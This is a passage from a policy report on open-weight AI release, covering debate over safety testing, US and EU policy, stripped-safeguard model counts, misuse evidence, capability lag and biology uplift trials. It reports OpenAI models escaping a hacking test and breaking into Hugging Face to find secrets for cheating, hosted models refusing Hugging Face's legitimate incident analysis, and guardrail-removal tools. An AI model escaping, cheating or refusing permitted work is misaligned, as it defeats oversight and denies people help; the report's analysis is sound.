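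Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later. Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Amodei's main reason is that testing could show whether open models pose more risk and whether anyone can reduce it, so nobody should decide either question in advance. He suggests that GRAM, the method of confining knowledge to removable modules, might make open release safer.

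He also thinks that banning American companies from using Chinese models would restrict the wrong people, because those planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks some cooperation with China is possible because China has its own interest in preventing biological attacks. Global testing is a demanding condition, since C₀ in the cost measure depends on the cheapest model available anywhere, and a national testing rule can't raise it above the level set by models released abroad.

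Amodei disputes the letter's claim about defenders, and whether it holds probably depends on the field. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often publish a fix quickly, although many customers will be slow to install it. In biology, he argues, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. Broad access could therefore help defenders on balance in cybersecurity and attackers in biology, in which case a single rule for all open-weight models would be wrong for one of the two fields.

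Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. These financial interests don't make either side's arguments wrong.

Staged release is another way to deal with irreversibility. Under Thinking Machines' proposal, a developer first lets a small group use the model through an API, then opens monitored access to the public, and publishes the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, the developer can also offer a fine-tuning service, which keeps the weights with the provider but gives customers much of the freedom of open weights, including some freedom to misuse the model.

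The early stages give defenders time to repair systems before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic provided this time by first giving only a few trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. Staging also produces some evidence about misuse, but it is limited because a serious attacker has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights. Thinking Machines says the stages need not end in open release, but does not specify what evidence should justify each step or how to measure whether society is ready.

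Özcan and colleagues suggest an intermediate tier in which only credentialed researchers may download the most capable models, as with some medical databases. This would limit who holds the weights, but one leaked copy would undo that limit. They also suggest letting researchers work with a model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights, which avoids the problem of leaked copies but gives researchers less freedom.

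The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes using the same kind of evidence to increase openness. It suggests offering companies protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The capability-transfer view is compatible with each of these policies. Suppose everyone agreed that a release would cut the cost of finding a certain kind of software flaw from $100,000 to $1,000. The letter's signatories could welcome it because defenders would save the same $99,000. Amodei could accept the figures and still want a test of whether attackers would gain more. Thinking Machines could give software companies a few months' head start. They disagree about who would use the capability, how fast defences can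 improve and what people would lose if the model stayed closed.

They also differ on what to do while the answers are uncertain. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". With published weights, evidence of harm would come too late for that model and could inform only the next decision. But a developer who waits for proof of safety may wait indefinitely, since a worst-case test can't provide it, and the people who would have used the model have to go without it.

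### Government action up to December 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers both open-weight and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025 to help developers comply, recommends that developers of both kinds adopt core safety measures before release. Because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor after release, the code recommends that their developers concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

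The United States has relied on voluntary testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a framework that lets developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval.

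This framework's treatment of open weights is unclear. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the plan would exempt them, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models made by American companies. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finalised the framework that month but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot easily check what it covers.

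Exempting open-weight models from testing before release is difficult to justify if the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities, because testing them after release is too late to prevent the transfer of those capabilities. A better argument for an exemption is that most open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, but this is a reason to set a capability threshold and apply it to both open and closed models.

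On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists its main commitments, including internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, and outside audits. For a downloaded model, the monitoring can cover training but not what users do with their copies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies agreed in early December that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

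Governments can also act before the weights exist. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Anthropic likewise supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, partly because this would make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by December, members of both parties were trying to add tighter chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

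Two bills in Congress deal with models more directly. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It would protect government users from risks such as hidden behaviour in a model, but it would not stop someone elsewhere from using the weights to cause harm.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, is closer to Anthropic's proposal. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access before the first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could support serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have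 to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. The requirement for modified versions would be hard to enforce for open weights, because anyone who downloads them could make the most dangerous modification on a private machine without reporting it. The review before first release would therefore have to include a worst-case test.

The bill went to two House committees with only weeks of the session left. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models.

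## Evidence from modified copies in use and trials with people

Worst-case tests estimate what other people could turn a model into. Finding out what people have done with released models is harder, because nobody monitors private copies. The available evidence comes from hosting sites, investigations of misuse, comparisons with hosted models, and experiments in which novices worked with help from an AI model.

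### Counting the altered copies

In May 2026, an NPR story carried by WXXI News reported that the number of models on Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed by one particular method rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000. The story also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, which found that this method accounts for more than half of the models on the site with refusals removed. If so, the total was probably between 6,000 and 12,000.

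Listings can outnumber distinct models because uploaders often publish the same altered model in several compressed sizes, and different people may alter the same original. Hugging Face as a whole also grew over those two years, so part of the tenfold rise may reflect a larger supply of models to alter. But the count misses copies that people keep to themselves or share elsewhere.

*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times in May 2026, gives figures from the developer of one program for removing guardrails. He said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded these models 13 million times. That is about 3,700 downloads per model, though a few popular ones probably account for most of the total.

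The number of users may be lower or higher than the 13 million downloads. It may be lower because a server that fetches the file each time it restarts may add to the count each time, and one enthusiast may try a dozen versions in an evening. It may be higher because one download may supply a website with thousands of visitors. Not every download leads to harm. The users include security researchers as well as the fiction writers and irritated hobbyists, and police may use an altered model to simulate a terrorist's planning.

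The figures do show that people routinely remove safeguards and that the results are easy to find. The program's developer said he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that the method is a known challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its own models internally before launch.

### Documented misuse

The best evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, among other sources. Investigators can find the actual images, so this evidence doesn't depend on download counts or on what people claim in forums.

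In this case the model's output is the harm, and the user needs no laboratory or further skill. People have also fine-tuned and shared models for this purpose, so the cost of adding an ability (*a* in the cost measure) did not stop them. However, the finding only ranks the tools that offenders use, and does not show how much of the material would exist without released weights.

Evidence about text models is thinner. Casper and colleagues cite a researcher who found open-weight models that people had fine-tuned for malicious tasks. WXXI News describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended a program that removes refusals to a person interested in scam calls. Such posts are evidence of interest, but the claim may be false and the person may not have followed the recommendation. The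 Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, got altered models to answer questions about biological weapons and malware. This confirms that the refusals were gone, but not that the answers would have been useful in practice.

The small number of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, since someone who misuses a model on a private computer leaves no record with the model's developer. It is also unclear how much of the known misuse depended on released weights, because people have used hosted chatbots to plan violence too, despite their safeguards.

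### How far open models trail closed ones

How useful an altered copy is depends on how capable the original model was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. It used a lenient test, recalculating the index many times with resampled benchmark scores and counting the open model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. The lag would lengthen to six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

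The average score gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the comparison suggests a lag longer than four months. The lenient test probably explains much of the discrepancy. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

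Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their most capable models, so the index can't include them.

A general index is weak evidence of a model's ability in any one dangerous subject. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cybersecurity separately in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also ran them in simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

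AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse in the 32-step attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best. By October, the newer GLM-5.3 led open-weight models on a cybersecurity index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

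| Estimate | What the test covers | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
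| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

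Cost matters as well as ability. At advertised prices, a full-length run in a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times. Repeated attempts may make up for some of the difference in skill, but not on a step that the cheaper model can never complete.

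If the lag is several months, the safeguards on a hosted model protect a given ability for roughly that long, until an open-weight model has it too. But a past lag is a poor guide to whether open models will match a sudden jump. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict when open models will reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and it helped with offensive work without objecting.

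### What novices could do with a model's help

A model's knowledge is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can act on it. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether an untrained person could use such answers to do the work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 access to the internet alone. Everyone then worked without human guidance in a stocked laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. The researchers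 turned off the companies' safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

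Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting much higher success rates. They assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish, or roughly 14 people and 31. They calculate that, with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86%, and an average benefit of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

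The individual tasks help explain the result. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Assembling DNA went worse because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with AI submitted their first orders faster but were no more likely to order the right things. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

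This is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists within two months. It isn't evidence that the models gave no help, and it isn't direct evidence about trained biologists, who may be better at catching a model's mistakes. The researchers also warn against treating the result as a worst case. Participants had to work alone and could not study at home, whereas a serious attacker could work with others and study at home. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into a single project.

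All the models in the trial were closed, but open-weight models have since caught up with some of them. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5, released with open weights in January 2026, scored slightly above o3. If its biology skills are comparable to o3's, the trial gives a rough idea of what a novice could have done in early 2026 with an open-weight model, even one with all its refusals removed. Later models may help more, especially if they make fewer errors with DNA sequences. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

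Work at a computer produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests experts took, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

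Only ten people without a science background answered the written questions, and only 47 with a science background did the programming tasks. A large ratio can also accompany a low score. The Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, while experts scored 22%. Still, the effect is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

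The choice of models can't explain the difference between the two studies, since participants in both had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so even on written tasks the user sometimes limited the result. In the laboratory, the user also has to do all the work by hand.

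Nearly 90% of participants in their study reported little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, although they were using models with safeguards. A model without refusals would have saved them little effort on these tasks. In the cost measure, C₀ was already low because the hosted models answered, so a release would transfer less capability.

Even a large benefit in the laboratory might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it makes sense if most people who could cause an outbreak don't want to, and those who do face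 other obstacles.

In cybersecurity the user's manual skill matters much less, because the model can carry out the work itself. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had taken security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. The model did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Skilled researchers ran the experiment, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do. But anyone can download the weights, and using this ability didn't require the kind of manual technique that most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at.

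### Defenders with the same weights

Defenders can use that ability too. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into some of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried to use leading hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and reports that they refused much of the work.

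Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to reconstruct the timeline, work out which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. None of the attacker's data, or the stolen credentials in it, had to leave the company's systems.

The intruder turned out to be a group of models run by OpenAI, a closed developer. The models, one of which was unreleased, had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI says they were looking for secret information that would let them cheat. It also confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage and using models with released weights to reconstruct the attack.

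This is a well-documented example of a benefit, but it is a single case, and Hugging Face has an interest in telling the story because its business depends on open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the view of Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that systems which stop one attack can help to fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face also has its own security engineers and the hardware to run a large model at short notice, while many organisations have neither.

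Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could remove part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them, but the victim would still have to send its logs, including any live credentials in them, to another company.
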